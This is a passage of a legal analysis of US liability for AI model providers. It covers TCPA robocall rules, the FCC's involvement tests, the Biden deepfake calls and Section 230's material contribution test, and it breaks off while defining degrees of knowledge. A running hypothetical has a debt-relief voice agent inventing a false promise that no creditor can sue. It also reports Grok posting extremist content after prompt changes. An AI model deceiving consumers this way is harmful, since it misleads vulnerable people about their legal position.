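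Under the Act and the FCC's rules, a caller generally needs the recipient's consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice, and for telemarketing the consent must be in writing. The FCC confirmed in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial. Telemarketers must also avoid numbers on the national do-not-call list, and a separate provision bans unsolicited fax advertisements. According to the FCC's *Declaratory Ruling and Order* (2015), a recipient can sue for $500 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater, with triple damages for a wilful or knowing violation.

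The debt-relief company's agent could break both the artificial-voice rule and the do-not-call rule with one phone call. Neither rule depends on whether the agent tells the truth, so a consumer misled by the promise that no creditor can sue would need another law to challenge that promise. The content of a call matters under the TCPA mainly because it helps show who made the call.

### Fax broadcasters

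The FCC first developed a test of involvement for junk faxes. Advertisers hired fax broadcasters, companies that send faxes in bulk, and the FCC had to decide whether the broadcasters were liable too. In 1992 it exempted companies that merely transmit other people's faxes, unless they had "a high degree of involvement or actual notice of an illegal use" and failed to take steps to prevent that use. The FCC took these words from its 1987 decision on common carriers, so the fax rule derives from the protection given to telephone companies.

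A 1995 order repeated the exemption, and in 2003 the FCC amended its rules to clarify that the exemption depends on what the broadcaster actually does. According to the FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2020), the agency made highly involved broadcasters liable in order to place liability "at the source of the offending behavior".

The wording leaves some doubt about whether a highly involved broadcaster can avoid liability by trying to prevent unlawful faxes. In December 2000 the FCC read it strictly in a citation (a formal warning) to the president of Fax.com, a California broadcaster that had sent advertisements for a company called Colorjet. The FCC (2000) threatened fines of up to $11,000 for each later violation if Fax.com had been highly involved on any sender's behalf, or had kept faxing for Colorjet without making sure that the recipients had given permission. On this reading, precautions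 help a broadcaster that only knows about the unlawful faxes but do not excuse one that helped to run the campaign.

The FCC also sent Fax.com questions that give a fair idea of what it meant by involvement. It asked whether the company had controlled or helped to determine the content of the advertisements, who had compiled the lists of fax numbers, and, if Fax.com had worked on the lists, how it had established that the people on them had agreed to receive faxes. The FCC also wanted copies of Fax.com's own advertising. A fax broadcaster that advertises that it will run a customer's whole campaign would struggle to convince a regulator that it only operated the machines.

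Fax.com had its own database of fax numbers. It assured advertisers that it ran a "fully legal service" and had permission to fax the businesses in the database. The FCC found that the company had gone to great lengths to deceive its clients, and in 2004 fined it about $5.4 million.

An advertiser can escape liability for faxes that a broadcaster sends without its approval. In *Bridgeview*, a 2016 case, a business owner approved faxes to 100 businesses within 20 miles of Terre Haute, Indiana, but the broadcaster sent nearly 5,000 across three states. In *Paldo*, decided the same year, a broadcaster promised to show a property company the advertisement and the list of recipients for approval, then sent more than 10,000 faxes without doing so. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in both cases that the unauthorised faxes were not sent on the advertiser's behalf.

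The FCC adopted the same position in 2020. If a broadcaster's deception leaves the advertiser unable to control the campaign, the broadcaster alone is liable. An advertiser that learns of the deception and does nothing loses this protection.

The same reasoning could apply if a model provider told the debt-relief company that it had checked the contact list against the do-not-call list when it had not. The provider might then be liable instead of the company. *Bridgeview* is less helpful if the model starts calling people outside the approved list. Like the business owner in Indiana, the company could say that it never authorised those calls, but in his case there was a broadcaster to sue. A model cannot be sued because it is not a legal person, and the fax cases do not settle whether its provider would take the broadcaster's place.

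### The test for calls and texts

The rule for calls came from a dispute about DISH Network, which sold satellite television partly through independent retailers that telemarketed on its behalf. In 2013 the FCC ruled that the party that initiates a call is the one whose actions "physically place" it. Merely having some part in the events that lead to the call is generally not enough. DISH could still be liable for its retailers' calls under agency law.

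The FCC's 2015 order set out a two-part test for who initiated a call. A court should determine who took the steps needed to physically place the call, and whether anyone else was so involved that the law should treat them as having initiated it too. A company can therefore be a caller without operating the dialling equipment. The court should consider all the circumstances, including whether a platform helped its clients fake the number shown to recipients or knowingly let them use its service for unlawful calls.

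The FCC applied the test to three phone apps whose makers had asked for rulings.

**YouMail** let users send an automatic text to people who had left them a voicemail. The user decided whether to send replies, which groups of callers would get them and what the replies would say. YouMail added to each reply a link to its website, where the recipient could opt out of future replies. The FCC held that YouMail did not make these calls. It considered the link too small a part of the message to matter, and each reply went only to a person who had just called.

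**TextMe** offered free texts and calls, and it grew by having users invite their friends. A user tapped an invite button, chose some or all of the contacts in their phone, and tapped again to send an invitation that TextMe had written. The FCC called TextMe's control over the content "a reason for concern", but still held that the user made the call, because the user's choices in effect programmed the dialling system.

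**Glide** was a video-messaging app that also sent invitations. One recipient told the FCC that, before late July 2013, Glide automatically texted everyone in a user's address book unless the user opted out. Glide answered that users decided whether, when and to whom to send invitations, and that by then they could edit the wording. The FCC did not decide which account was right, but it held that Glide would be the maker of any invitations it sent automatically, with little or no control by the user.

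| App | Who decided whether to send | Who chose the recipients | Who wrote the message | Maker of the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouMail | The user | The user | Mostly the user | The user |
| TextMe | The user | The user | TextMe | The user |
| Glide, if automatic | Glide | Glide | Glide | Glide |

The rulings depend largely on who decided whether to send a message, who would receive it, and what it would say. These decisions do not carry equal weight. TextMe wrote every invitation and still was not the caller, so controlling the content is not enough, at least where a person deliberately picks the recipients and presses the button to send. None of the app rulings covers a supplier that chooses the recipients while its customer writes the message and launches the campaign. Under the fax rule, that supplier would face a serious risk of liability.

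In *Saunders v. Dyck-O'Neal* (2025), a court later applied the same approach to a debt collector that had given a platform called VoApps a file of numbers, a message and a delivery time. The court held that the collector had initiated the calls even though VoApps delivered them, as the National Law Review reports. A supplier should want this arrangement, because the customer made all the choices and the platform carried them out.

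The 2015 order also dealt with calling systems divided between companies. A beauty salon gave its customers' details to a marketing company, Textmunications, which stored them and paid another company, Air2Web, to send the texts. Textmunications and Air2Web both argued that they had no autodialler, which the Act restricts, because one stored the numbers and the other dialled them. The FCC held that separately owned equipment could together form an autodialler, but it did not decide which company was liable. AI calling systems are often split similarly between a model provider, an integrator and a carrier, and a court may be just as unwilling to let the division take a system outside the Act.

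### The fake Biden calls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, nearly 10,000 voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice urged them to "save" their vote for November, implying that they could not vote in both elections. The League of Women Voters and three individual voters sued over the calls, alleging voter intimidation and violations of the TCPA and state law (League of Women Voters, 2024). The case is useful because a different party handled nearly every stage of the campaign.

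Steve Kramer, a political consultant, devised the scheme and paid for the recording. The day before the calls, he asked the company Voice Broadcasting to send the message to 25,000 numbers and told it to show the telephone number of Kathy Sullivan, a prominent local Democrat, as the caller's. These details come from a magistrate judge's report to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire (2024).

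Kramer never answered the suit. In November 2025 the court entered a default judgment against him on all four counts, awarded damages to the three voters and permanently barred him from similar schemes, according to Free Speech For People, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs. Because he defaulted, the court treated the alleged facts as admitted, and no trial established them. The FCC had separately fined Kramer $6 million. He was found not guilty in the criminal case, but the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire (2025) noted that this did not prevent civil claims under different statutes.

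Kramer hired a New Orleans magician to produce the voice imitation with AI, according to the National Law Review's *New Hampshire Deepfake Scandal TCPA Lawsuit* (2025). The plaintiffs sued neither the magician nor the company whose software cloned the voice. Of everyone involved, the software company most resembled a model provider that sells only access. It paid nothing in this case, but no court considered whether it could have been liable.

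**The dialling platform.** Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of its affiliate, Life Corporation, to start the calls. On March 26, 2025, the court refused to dismiss the case against the two companies, which had argued in part that they had not initiated the calls. The court assumed, without deciding, that neither company had physically placed the calls, but held that the plaintiffs had alleged enough involvement to make both potentially liable. It also repeated the FCC's warning that platforms cannot simply "blame their customers".

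One allegation was that Voice Broadcasting had helped refine the message. At its suggestion, Kramer added a closing line telling people to call Sullivan's personal number to stop further calls. YouMail had also contributed an opt-out notice, which the FCC thought too minor to matter. But YouMail's notice linked to real opt-out instructions, and its users controlled nearly everything else, while Voice Broadcasting's line sent annoyed voters to a woman who had nothing to do with the calls. A small addition to a script can evidently count heavily when it is part of a deception and the company that suggested it also helps deliver the message.

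The platforms settled before any court decided whether the allegations were true. In the *Consent Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025), they acknowledged that the calls "had the potential to intimidate voters". They agreed to have staff listen to each campaign's recording before it goes out and check that the client is allowed to use the number displayed. If a campaign turns out to be intimidating or uses a faked number, they must cancel the client's contract without a refund and alert the authorities. The judgment mentions no payment to the plaintiffs, and each side bore its own costs.

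This settlement requires the platforms to review every client message, which is slightly awkward because a supplier is safest under the FCC's rulings when it has little to do with its clients' messages. Reviewing a message to block it is different from helping to write it, but a reviewer who suggests a correction is starting to help write the message.

Life Corporation routed the calls to Lingo Telecom, which carried them to voters. Lingo paid the FCC $1 million, according to NHPR's *Telecom company that sent Biden ‘deepfake’ calls to NH voters* (2024), to settle claims that it had broken its own duty to verify the numbers its callers displayed. That settlement therefore did not depend on treating Lingo as one of the campaign's organisers. The League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) ended the plaintiffs' claims against Lingo and prevents them from bringing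 those claims again. The terms of the plaintiffs' settlement with Lingo are confidential, according to Free Speech For People (2025), so it is unclear whether Lingo paid them anything.

### Claims against a texting platform and OpenAI

A platform can face a TCPA claim for helping with a campaign even if the campaign involves no impersonation or fake opt-out line. In *Connor v. Servicequick*, Jay Connor said he received two texts without consenting to them. ServiceQuik allegedly sent them through a texting platform called Woosender. Connor also sued Woosender, alleging that it went far beyond supplying software by "actually setting up and providing intimate support for their customers' campaigns and strategies".

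On October 8, 2025, a federal court in Colorado refused to dismiss the claim against Woosender. It held that these allegations, together with the allegation that Woosender sent the texts, described the "direct connection" to a message that the DISH ruling requires. The court did not find that Woosender had done any of this. Woosender could still win by showing, for example, that ServiceQuik wrote the texts, loaded the numbers and started the campaign without help.

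TCPAWorld's *Platform Liabile for Illegal Calls* (2025) warns that even a platform's support, training or sales staff could make it liable by getting too involved. The warning is sensible, even though the blog belongs to a law firm that advertises its services to such platforms and so has a reason to make the ruling sound alarming. "Setting up" could cover anything from resetting a customer's password to designing the whole campaign, and the court did not say how much involvement creates liability.

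Courts dismiss claims when plaintiffs allege too little about the defendant's own role. *TCPA Tracker* (2025) describes a suit over recorded calls from "Ashley, your health center representative", checking whether people qualified for Medicare plans. The plaintiff alleged that outside marketers made the calls for the defendant and transferred interested people to it. The court dismissed the case, emphasising that a plaintiff must plausibly connect the defendant to the calls. Connor had described what Woosender did for its customers, which made his complaint harder to dismiss.

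In December 2025, William Lowry, a Virginia consumer, sued OpenAI and the communications company Twilio. He said that a business called Fresh Start Group had texted him from numbers obtained from Twilio, and that OpenAI was directly liable for the texts. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Liable for Robocalls/Texts* (2025) reported that he wanted to represent everyone in the United States whose number was on the do-not-call list and who had received marketing messages generated on an OpenAI platform without giving OpenAI consent. There appears to be no reported decision on whether such a claim can succeed.

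Based on the reported allegations, Lowry's case against OpenAI looks weaker than Connor's against Woosender. If Fresh Start Group chose the recipients and decided to text them, OpenAI contributed at most the words, as TextMe did. Lowry's case would be stronger with evidence that OpenAI helped design the campaign, or knew about the unlawful texts and let them continue. The *National Law Review* article suggests it might be enough that OpenAI "should have known" of widespread violations. The FCC's 2015 order refers to a platform that has "knowingly allowed" unlawful use, and actual knowledge is harder to prove.

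The same article estimates OpenAI's theoretical exposure at about $1 billion a day, or two million unlawful messages at $500 each, and more than $1 trillion over four years. The author had no statistics on how many messages rely on OpenAI's models and thought a court would never approve such a broad class. The estimate is best read as an illustration of how quickly $500 awards add up when one supplier serves thousands of callers.

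### *McLaughlin* and the authority of the FCC's rulings

Much of this law consists of the FCC's interpretation of a few words in the Act. In June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a junk-fax case, that the FCC's reading of the TCPA no longer binds district courts in private suits. Those courts must interpret the Act themselves, while giving the FCC's view appropriate respect. The court in the New Hampshire case had refused to dismiss it three months before *McLaughlin*. *Connor* was decided after *McLaughlin*, and the court still relied on the DISH ruling.

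The effects have been clearest in disputes over text messages. The FCC has long treated a text as a call, but the do-not-call provision lets a person sue after receiving more than one "telephone call" within a year. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) reported that a federal court in Illinois was the first to hold, after *McLaughlin*, that texts do not support a do-not-call claim. Another court reached the same conclusion based on the Act's plain language, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). That court also refused to hold the company's chief executive personally liable, because the complaint contained too little about whether he had directly taken part in the conduct or authorised it. An embedded engineer who sets up a campaign might be easier to connect to it than a chief executive.

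Other courts still agree with the FCC. The National Law Review reported that a federal court in Oregon found the FCC's guidance "congruent with Congress's overarching goals". In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, held that texts are calls, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026). But the next month a court in Georgia rejected a do-not-call claim over texts. Hogan Lovells' *District Courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not Call claims* describes that suit, which was against 1800Flowers. Kelley Drye noted that Seventh Circuit judges had also expressed doubt, during oral argument, that a "call" includes a text.

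The Ninth Circuit majority also held that the sender had not made a prerecorded-voice call by texting a video with a recorded voice, because the recipient had to choose to press play. Judge Rawlinson dissented on this point because she thought using a recorded voice was enough, whether or not the voice began the call. The majority's reasoning would not cover the debt-relief agent's phone calls, since the agent starts talking when the consumer answers.

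*McLaughlin* could lead courts to make the involvement test either more or less favourable to providers. A court might decide that, in ordinary usage, only the party that physically places a call "makes" it, and reject the FCC's view that a deeply involved helper does too. This would protect providers that design campaigns for others to send. But the fax broadcaster's exemption also rests on the FCC's orders. The Act forbids anyone to use a "computer, or other device to send" an unsolicited fax advertisement, which is what a broadcaster does. A supplier that persuades courts to disregard the FCC's orders could therefore also lose the exemption.

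### The debt-relief company's campaign

In the access-only version of the debt-relief case, the company decides to run the campaign, chooses whom to call and supplies the list. Its dialling software calls each number, and the provider's model starts talking when somebody answers. Neither the company nor the provider has chosen the exact words.

A consumer could argue that the provider controls the content because its model composes every sentence. Even if a court agreed, the provider would be much like TextMe, which wrote the whole message and was not the caller. The provider arguably has a stronger case, because nobody there knows what the agent will say, while TextMe's employees knew what the invitation said. The company gave the agent its sales task and could have checked the list. Under the FCC's test, the company initiated the calls and an access-only provider probably did not.

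The answer is less certain if the company gives the agent more freedom. Suppose it connects the agent to its whole customer database and tells it to sign up as many people in debt as possible. The model then chooses whom to call and when, and issues the command that makes the software dial. The user made those choices in the TextMe case. The company could still be the caller, because supplying the database and the goal is a way of programming the system. But no person at the company selected each recipient, so the provider loses some of the benefit of the TextMe ruling.

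The provider's other contributions are relevant to different parts of the test. Fine-tuning the model on old sales calls affects what the agent says, but not whom it calls. The same is true of a system prompt, unless it also tells the agent how to pick recipients. If the provider reads the transcripts, that could show it knowingly allowed unlawful calls, but only if the transcripts or other records reveal that the recipients had not consented or were on the do-not-call list.

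Choosing the recipients is the riskiest contribution. If the provider's engineer selects people who have missed two loan payments and schedules the calls for the evening, the provider has made the decisions that mattered most in the app rulings and done what the FCC asked Fax.com about in 2000. The provider could reply that the customer approved the campaign and was free to cancel it. That might persuade a court if the customer had examined the list, but not if a manager had clicked "approve" on a plan that only the engineer understood.

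Many real engagements will fall between these versions. If OpenAI's engineers connect an OpenAI Presence agent to a customer's contact database but let the customer choose the recipients, they have designed part of the system but not the campaign. A plaintiff would still describe this as "setting up" the campaign, and after *Connor* that description might keep the provider in the case until it could produce evidence of who made which decisions.

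The potential damages explain why a plaintiff would want the provider in the case. For 100,000 unlawful calls, the basic award would be:

100,000 × $500 = $50 million

If the violations were wilful or knowing, the maximum would be:

100,000 × $1,500 = $150 million

These figures fit the artificial-voice rule, under which a single call without consent is enough for a claim. The do-not-call rule, by contrast, allows a private claim only after more than one call within a year, and a court can award up to $500 for an ordinary violation. It also gives a defence to callers that took reasonable care to follow the rules. The debt-relief company could not use that defence because nobody had checked its list.

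Some courts would award less if the campaign included texts. If 40,000 of the 100,000 contacts were texts, and the court held that texts are not telephone calls for do-not-call purposes, damages for the 60,000 voice calls would come to $30 million, or $90 million if tripled. The texts might still break the separate rule on autodiallers. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, however, that rule has mostly covered equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence, not software that works through a company's own list.

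Whether damages are tripled depends on what the callers knew. A company that forgot to check its list would face the basic award, while one that knew the people on it had never consented could face triple damages. If a provider picked the recipients after the company falsely assured it that everyone had consented, the provider could still be liable as a caller, but it would have a good argument against triple damages.

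## Helping to write the content through prompts and templates

A claim over the debt-relief agent's promise that no creditor can sue depends on who is responsible for the words. In the United States, an online service facing such a claim usually first invokes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects it from liability for what other people write. The protection doesn't cover what the service helped to write, so a provider that drafts its customers' prompts needs to know what counts as helping.

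### The material contribution test

*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider." It defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two parties can therefore be content providers of the same sentence, and a website can be protected for one part of a page but not another. The statute has exceptions, including for federal crimes and intellectual property.

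Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York case about Prodigy, an early online service that deleted some offensive messages from its boards. The court held that this made Prodigy responsible, like a newspaper, for a libel it had missed. The ruling gave services a reason not to moderate. Section 230 removed that reason by letting a website delete some posts without becoming liable for the rest.

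Unlike the EU's hosting exemption, Section 230's protection still applies after a complaint. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, Goldman (2026) criticises a court for denying that protection to a passive message board, pointing out that the statute protects a decision to leave a post up as much as a decision to remove it.

Courts generally use the material contribution test from the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008) to decide when a service has helped to develop content. The website matched people renting out rooms with people looking for rooms. Subscribers had to choose answers from menus about their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they would bring children, and what they would accept in a housemate. The site displayed the answers on profile pages and used them to decide which listings each subscriber saw. Two fair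 housing groups sued for discrimination.

The court held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Roommates.com had no protection for the questions, which it wrote itself. It had no protection for the answers either, because nobody could use the site without choosing from its list. But it kept its protection for an "Additional Comments" box, where subscribers could write whatever they liked. Some wrote that they preferred white male housemates, although the site had asked only for a paragraph or two about themselves and the person they were looking for.

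The court also explained how the test applies to editing. A website that corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps its protection, but one that deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork" is responsible for the resulting libel.

The court rejected Roommates.com's argument that subscribers published their own profiles because they pressed the last button. It noted that a projectionist also presses the last button but isn't the film's only producer. The FCC gave more weight to that final step when it held that TextMe's users, not TextMe, had made the calls. A provider that helps write a message could therefore be partly responsible for its content even if it isn't the caller.

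Three of the eleven judges dissented in part, warning that menus and search tools are everywhere online and that the majority had drawn no clear line. The majority answered that courts should decide close cases in the website's favour. Losing Section 230 protection removes one defence but does not by itself make a website liable. Roommates.com eventually won in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that the housing laws did not apply to the choice of a housemate.

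Two later appeals court cases applied the test to websites that did more than host content. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a website sold people's private telephone records, which outside researchers obtained to fill customers' orders, often by fraud. Accusearch said that the information came from the researchers. The court held that a service is responsible for content if it specifically encourages what is offensive about it, and that Accusearch had done this by paying for records it knew the researchers were getting illegally.

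*Jones v. Dirty World* (2014) reached the opposite result. Anonymous users of a gossip site posted sexual allegations about Sarah Jones, a teacher and professional football cheerleader. The site's operator chose which submissions to publish and added jeering comments of his own. A jury awarded Jones $338,000, but the appeals court reversed the verdict. It held that the operator had not contributed to what made the posts defamatory, and that approving of a libel after someone else has written it is not the same as developing it. Unlike his comments, a prompt comes before the model's statement and helps to shape it.

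### *Anderson v. TikTok* and the platform's own speech

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations, even though users had made all the content. TikTok's algorithm had recommended to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint, and she died after trying it. The Supreme Court had recently said that a platform's selection of posts can be its own expression, protected by the First Amendment. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were therefore TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 covers only the speech of others.

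Other courts disagree. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), in which a New York appeals court held that recommendation algorithms keep their protection. The court feared the opposite rule would expose platforms to practically unlimited liability for what their users post.

If *Anderson* is right, a model provider is in a weak position, because composing a sentence contributes more than picking a video. The Third Circuit did suggest that the result might change if the girl had searched for the video herself. That distinction could apply to a chatbot answering a question, but hardly to the debt-relief agent when it phones people who never asked to hear from it.

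### The authorship of a model's output

The argument that a model's output is the provider's own content has four premises:

1. Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided.
2. A company that is partly responsible for creating a statement is one of its content providers.
3. The model composes statements that neither the customer nor the user supplied.
4. The provider is responsible for what the model composes, because it trained the model and usually runs it.

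The first two come straight from the statute, so the dispute is about the others.

The third premise is true of only some outputs. A model that accurately translates a customer's brochure adds little, and the statute expressly covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or translate it. But a model that drops a "not" from a summary makes the same change as the editor in the Ninth Circuit's example, although nobody intended it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) acknowledges that a platform blurs the line between publishing and creating when it transforms users' content and publishes the result.

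It seems a poor defense for a provider to say that everything the model knows came from other people's text when the statement in question appears nowhere in that text. Similarly, a journalist who writes a false article is still its author, however many honest articles they have read.

One objection to the fourth premise is that a model only does what someone asks. On this view, asking for a libel is like searching for a "white roommate", which the Ninth Circuit said would not make an ordinary search engine responsible. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has even sued a user over what Grok produced. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* notes that the timing is awkward because a British MP and the city of Baltimore are suing xAI on the theory that the company is responsible.

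The objection has some merit, because it is hard to justify holding the company liable if a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards, as a commentator named Miers told Reason. The same article quotes Goldman's suggestion that the law might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". But the provider would still lose the protection, because being responsible "in part" is enough to lose it. The provider needs to show that the unlawful element came from the user. It can do that when a user asks for a false accusation against a neighbour, but not when a user asks an honest question and the model invents the accusation.

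*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) concludes that AI should not have categorical immunity, and that the Section 230 analysis depends heavily on technical design. For example, a system that copies a passage from a web page has a better claim to protection than one that answers from its training alone. The paper also warns courts to consider which designs their rulings will encourage, because a rule that protected only copying might push providers towards models that repeat other people's errors word for word.

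Providers have a second possible defence in the First Amendment. Henderson's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* explains that a model's creators may have a right to speak through it. But a provider that claims the output as its own speech would undermine its first defence, that someone else supplied the output, much as in *Anderson*. It could avoid this contradiction by relying instead on users' right to receive information, which the paper also discusses.

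Scholars disagree about whose speech AI output would be. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) cites Lamo and Calo for the view that it belongs to the human programmers, and Massaro and Norton for the possibility that an advanced AI could have speech rights. The debt-relief case is easier, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

### Lawsuits over generated text

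Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reports that, as of February 2026, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. The ruling most relevant to prompts and templates came the next month, in *Bouck v. Meta*. The plaintiffs said that false advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had deceived them, and that Meta's AI had generated some of the ads' text and images. Meta invoked Section 230, but the court held that the statute does not cover such a "degree of participation", as Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

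*Bouck* resembles the debt-relief case more than most chatbot suits, because an advertiser used a supplier's AI to write to the public. But it is weak authority, because the court assumed the allegations were true and, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out, the decision does not bind other courts. The plaintiffs later lost anyway because federal securities law pre-empted their claims. Meta invoked Section 230 again in August, in a suit over fake investment advertisements that used real advisers' faces, as Stanciuc reports in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (2026).

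Defendants in other AI cases have not raised Section 230. One example is *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) in the Delaware Superior Court, where the activist Robby Starbuck sued over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including false reports of sexual assaults and a criminal record. Google argued instead that he had not properly alleged damage, publication to anyone else or actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory.

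On July 24, the judge refused to dismiss the case. She relied partly on the chatbot's alleged admissions that it had told falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. A chatbot's account of its own design is poor evidence, but a claim only has to be possible to survive a motion to dismiss in Delaware. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar falsehoods and dropped the case.

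OpenAI won an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI after seeing evidence of its warnings to users, and because Walters could not show that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing the answer would probably be false. So a provider can be the author of a statement under Section 230 and still not be liable for defamation.

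The Regional Court of Munich, in Germany, barred Google from repeating false claims that linked two publishers to scams. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources.

Character.AI did not claim Section 230 in a suit over its chatbots, and a lawyer or scholar interviewed by Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that companies doubt the defence. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to expressly exclude generative AI from the statute, but Congress did not pass it. Section 230 may now protect even a provider with a good argument less than before, because the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that the statute is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued, according to Techdirt. Mike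 Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, objects that the statute's main value was in ending weak cases early. The majority in *Roommates.com* had also said that the statute should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles".

### From a public guide to a prompt that asks for the lie

A provider can help with prompting without helping to write the unlawful statement. A public guide might advise customers to state the agent's task clearly, give it examples and test it before launch. Like the "Additional Comments" box, such a guide invites the customer to write something but leaves the substance to them. A guide would be different if it included a sample line claiming that creditors cannot sue.

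Reusable templates are harder to classify because much depends on what the customer has to fill in. Suppose a provider publishes a sales template with a field marked "Describe your service". If the debt-relief company fills it with lies, the provider has supplied only an open text box. But suppose the template won't run until the customer enters a "guaranteed saving" and a "guaranteed completion date". A company that negotiates with creditors can't honestly guarantee either. The customer picks the numbers, just as Roommates.com subscribers picked their answers, but the provider has made a false promise a condition of using the product. This is the ordinary form of prompting help that comes closest to the questions Roommates.com required.

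A provider that writes a prompt for one customer is the author of that prompt, but consumers hear only the model's replies. Under the material contribution test, what matters is how much the prompt added to the illegality of those replies. If an engineer spends a month on instructions that tell the agent to quote only approved figures and pass every legal question to a person, that provider has contributed less to a false promise than one that published a careless template in an afternoon.

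The clearest case for shared responsibility is a prompt that asks for the unlawful statement, such as an instruction to tell worried consumers that nobody can sue them. Such a prompt goes further than Roommates.com did, because that site's subscribers could choose among the answers. The provider might argue that its engineer only typed what the customer dictated. That could help if the engineer copied the words unchanged, but it would not help if the engineer turned the customer's rough idea into a persuasive pitch. *Accusearch* also suggests that encouraging the lie can be enough to make the provider responsible, even if somebody else words it.

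Many prompts fall between the last two kinds, because they make an unlawful statement more likely without requesting it. Two incidents at xAI show how large this effect can be. In May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, so the output was roughly what the prompt requested.

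The second incident, in July 2025, is more troubling for anyone who writes prompts. Grok praised Hitler and made other antisemitic posts. xAI blamed instructions that had been active for about 16 hours, not the underlying model. The instructions didn't mention Hitler, but they told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it had found the responsible lines through experiments, and that they led Grok to echo users' extremist views.

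xAI had a reason to blame a few deletable lines and not its model, and another company's model might have ignored the same instructions. Still, the incident makes it difficult to argue that a prompt contributes only what it literally requests. Under *Roommates.com*, a court would probably ask how directly the instruction led to the illegality. The Ninth Circuit described the website as facing suit for the "predictable consequences" of its design, but it also refused to remove protection for weak or implied encouragement. An instruction to be friendly would surely be too weak. An instruction never to let a worried consumer hang up without reassurance about lawsuits might not be.

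### The debt-relief sales script

Suppose the provider writes the debt-relief agent's system prompt, including a sales script. The script explains the programme accurately and urges the agent to sign people up. On the original facts, it contains neither the promise to wipe out half the debt nor the promise that no creditor can sue. Small changes to those facts alter how much the author of the script contributed:

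| False statement on the call | Where it came from | Contribution of the script's author |
|---|---|---|
| Half the debt will go within six months | The provider wrote the line | Clearly material |
| 90% of clients succeed | The company entered the figure in a blank | Probably not material, unless the script required a figure the company could not honestly give |
| No creditor can sue | The model invented it after the script told it to calm fears of lawsuits | Arguable |
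| No creditor can sue | The model invented it although the script banned legal advice | None through the script |

The provider would have no Section 230 protection for the line it wrote, and its defense on the merits would also be weak. Even the FTC commissioners who cleared Rytr accepted that a business can break the law by supplying deceptive marketing material for a seller to use on consumers. The provider would still be the script's author despite the company's approval.

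For the invented promises, the importance of the script depends on whether a court treats the model's output as the provider's content or the customer's. If it is the provider's, Section 230 would not protect the provider even if it had sold only access, so the script would matter mainly as evidence of fault. If a court instead treated the output as the customer's, by analogy with a user's search, the script could determine whether the provider keeps its protection. Treating the output as the provider's fits the statute better when nobody asked for the promise. There is also some doubt whether Section 230 covers a telephone conversation at all, although the agent's words travel over the internet before they reach the telephone line.

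Either way, both sides would want to know whether the script produced the promises, and they could find out with a test like xAI's. An expert could run 1,000 simulated calls with the full script and another 1,000 without the line about calming fears of lawsuits. Suppose the agent claims that no creditor can sue in 80 calls with the line and in 2 without it. The consumer would have good evidence that the provider's line contributed to the false claim, even though the claim appears nowhere in the script. If the figures were 80 and 78, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in the model itself, which would help the provider defend the script it wrote but would hardly help it as the maker of the model.

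## Monitoring the customer's use and knowing of misuse

A provider that only reads a customer's transcripts doesn't contribute to the calls, but it does learn what the agent is telling people. That matters because many of the rules on helping a wrongdoer depend on what the helper knew.

### Degrees of knowledge

**General awareness** means knowing that some customers misuse a product, but not knowing which ones. Every large model provider and every telephone company has it.

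**Constructive knowledge** means the law treats a company as knowing what a reasonably careful company in its place would have known. A "should have known" standard may require the company to investigate. "Reason to know" is narrower and usually requires the company only to draw the obvious conclusion from facts it already has.

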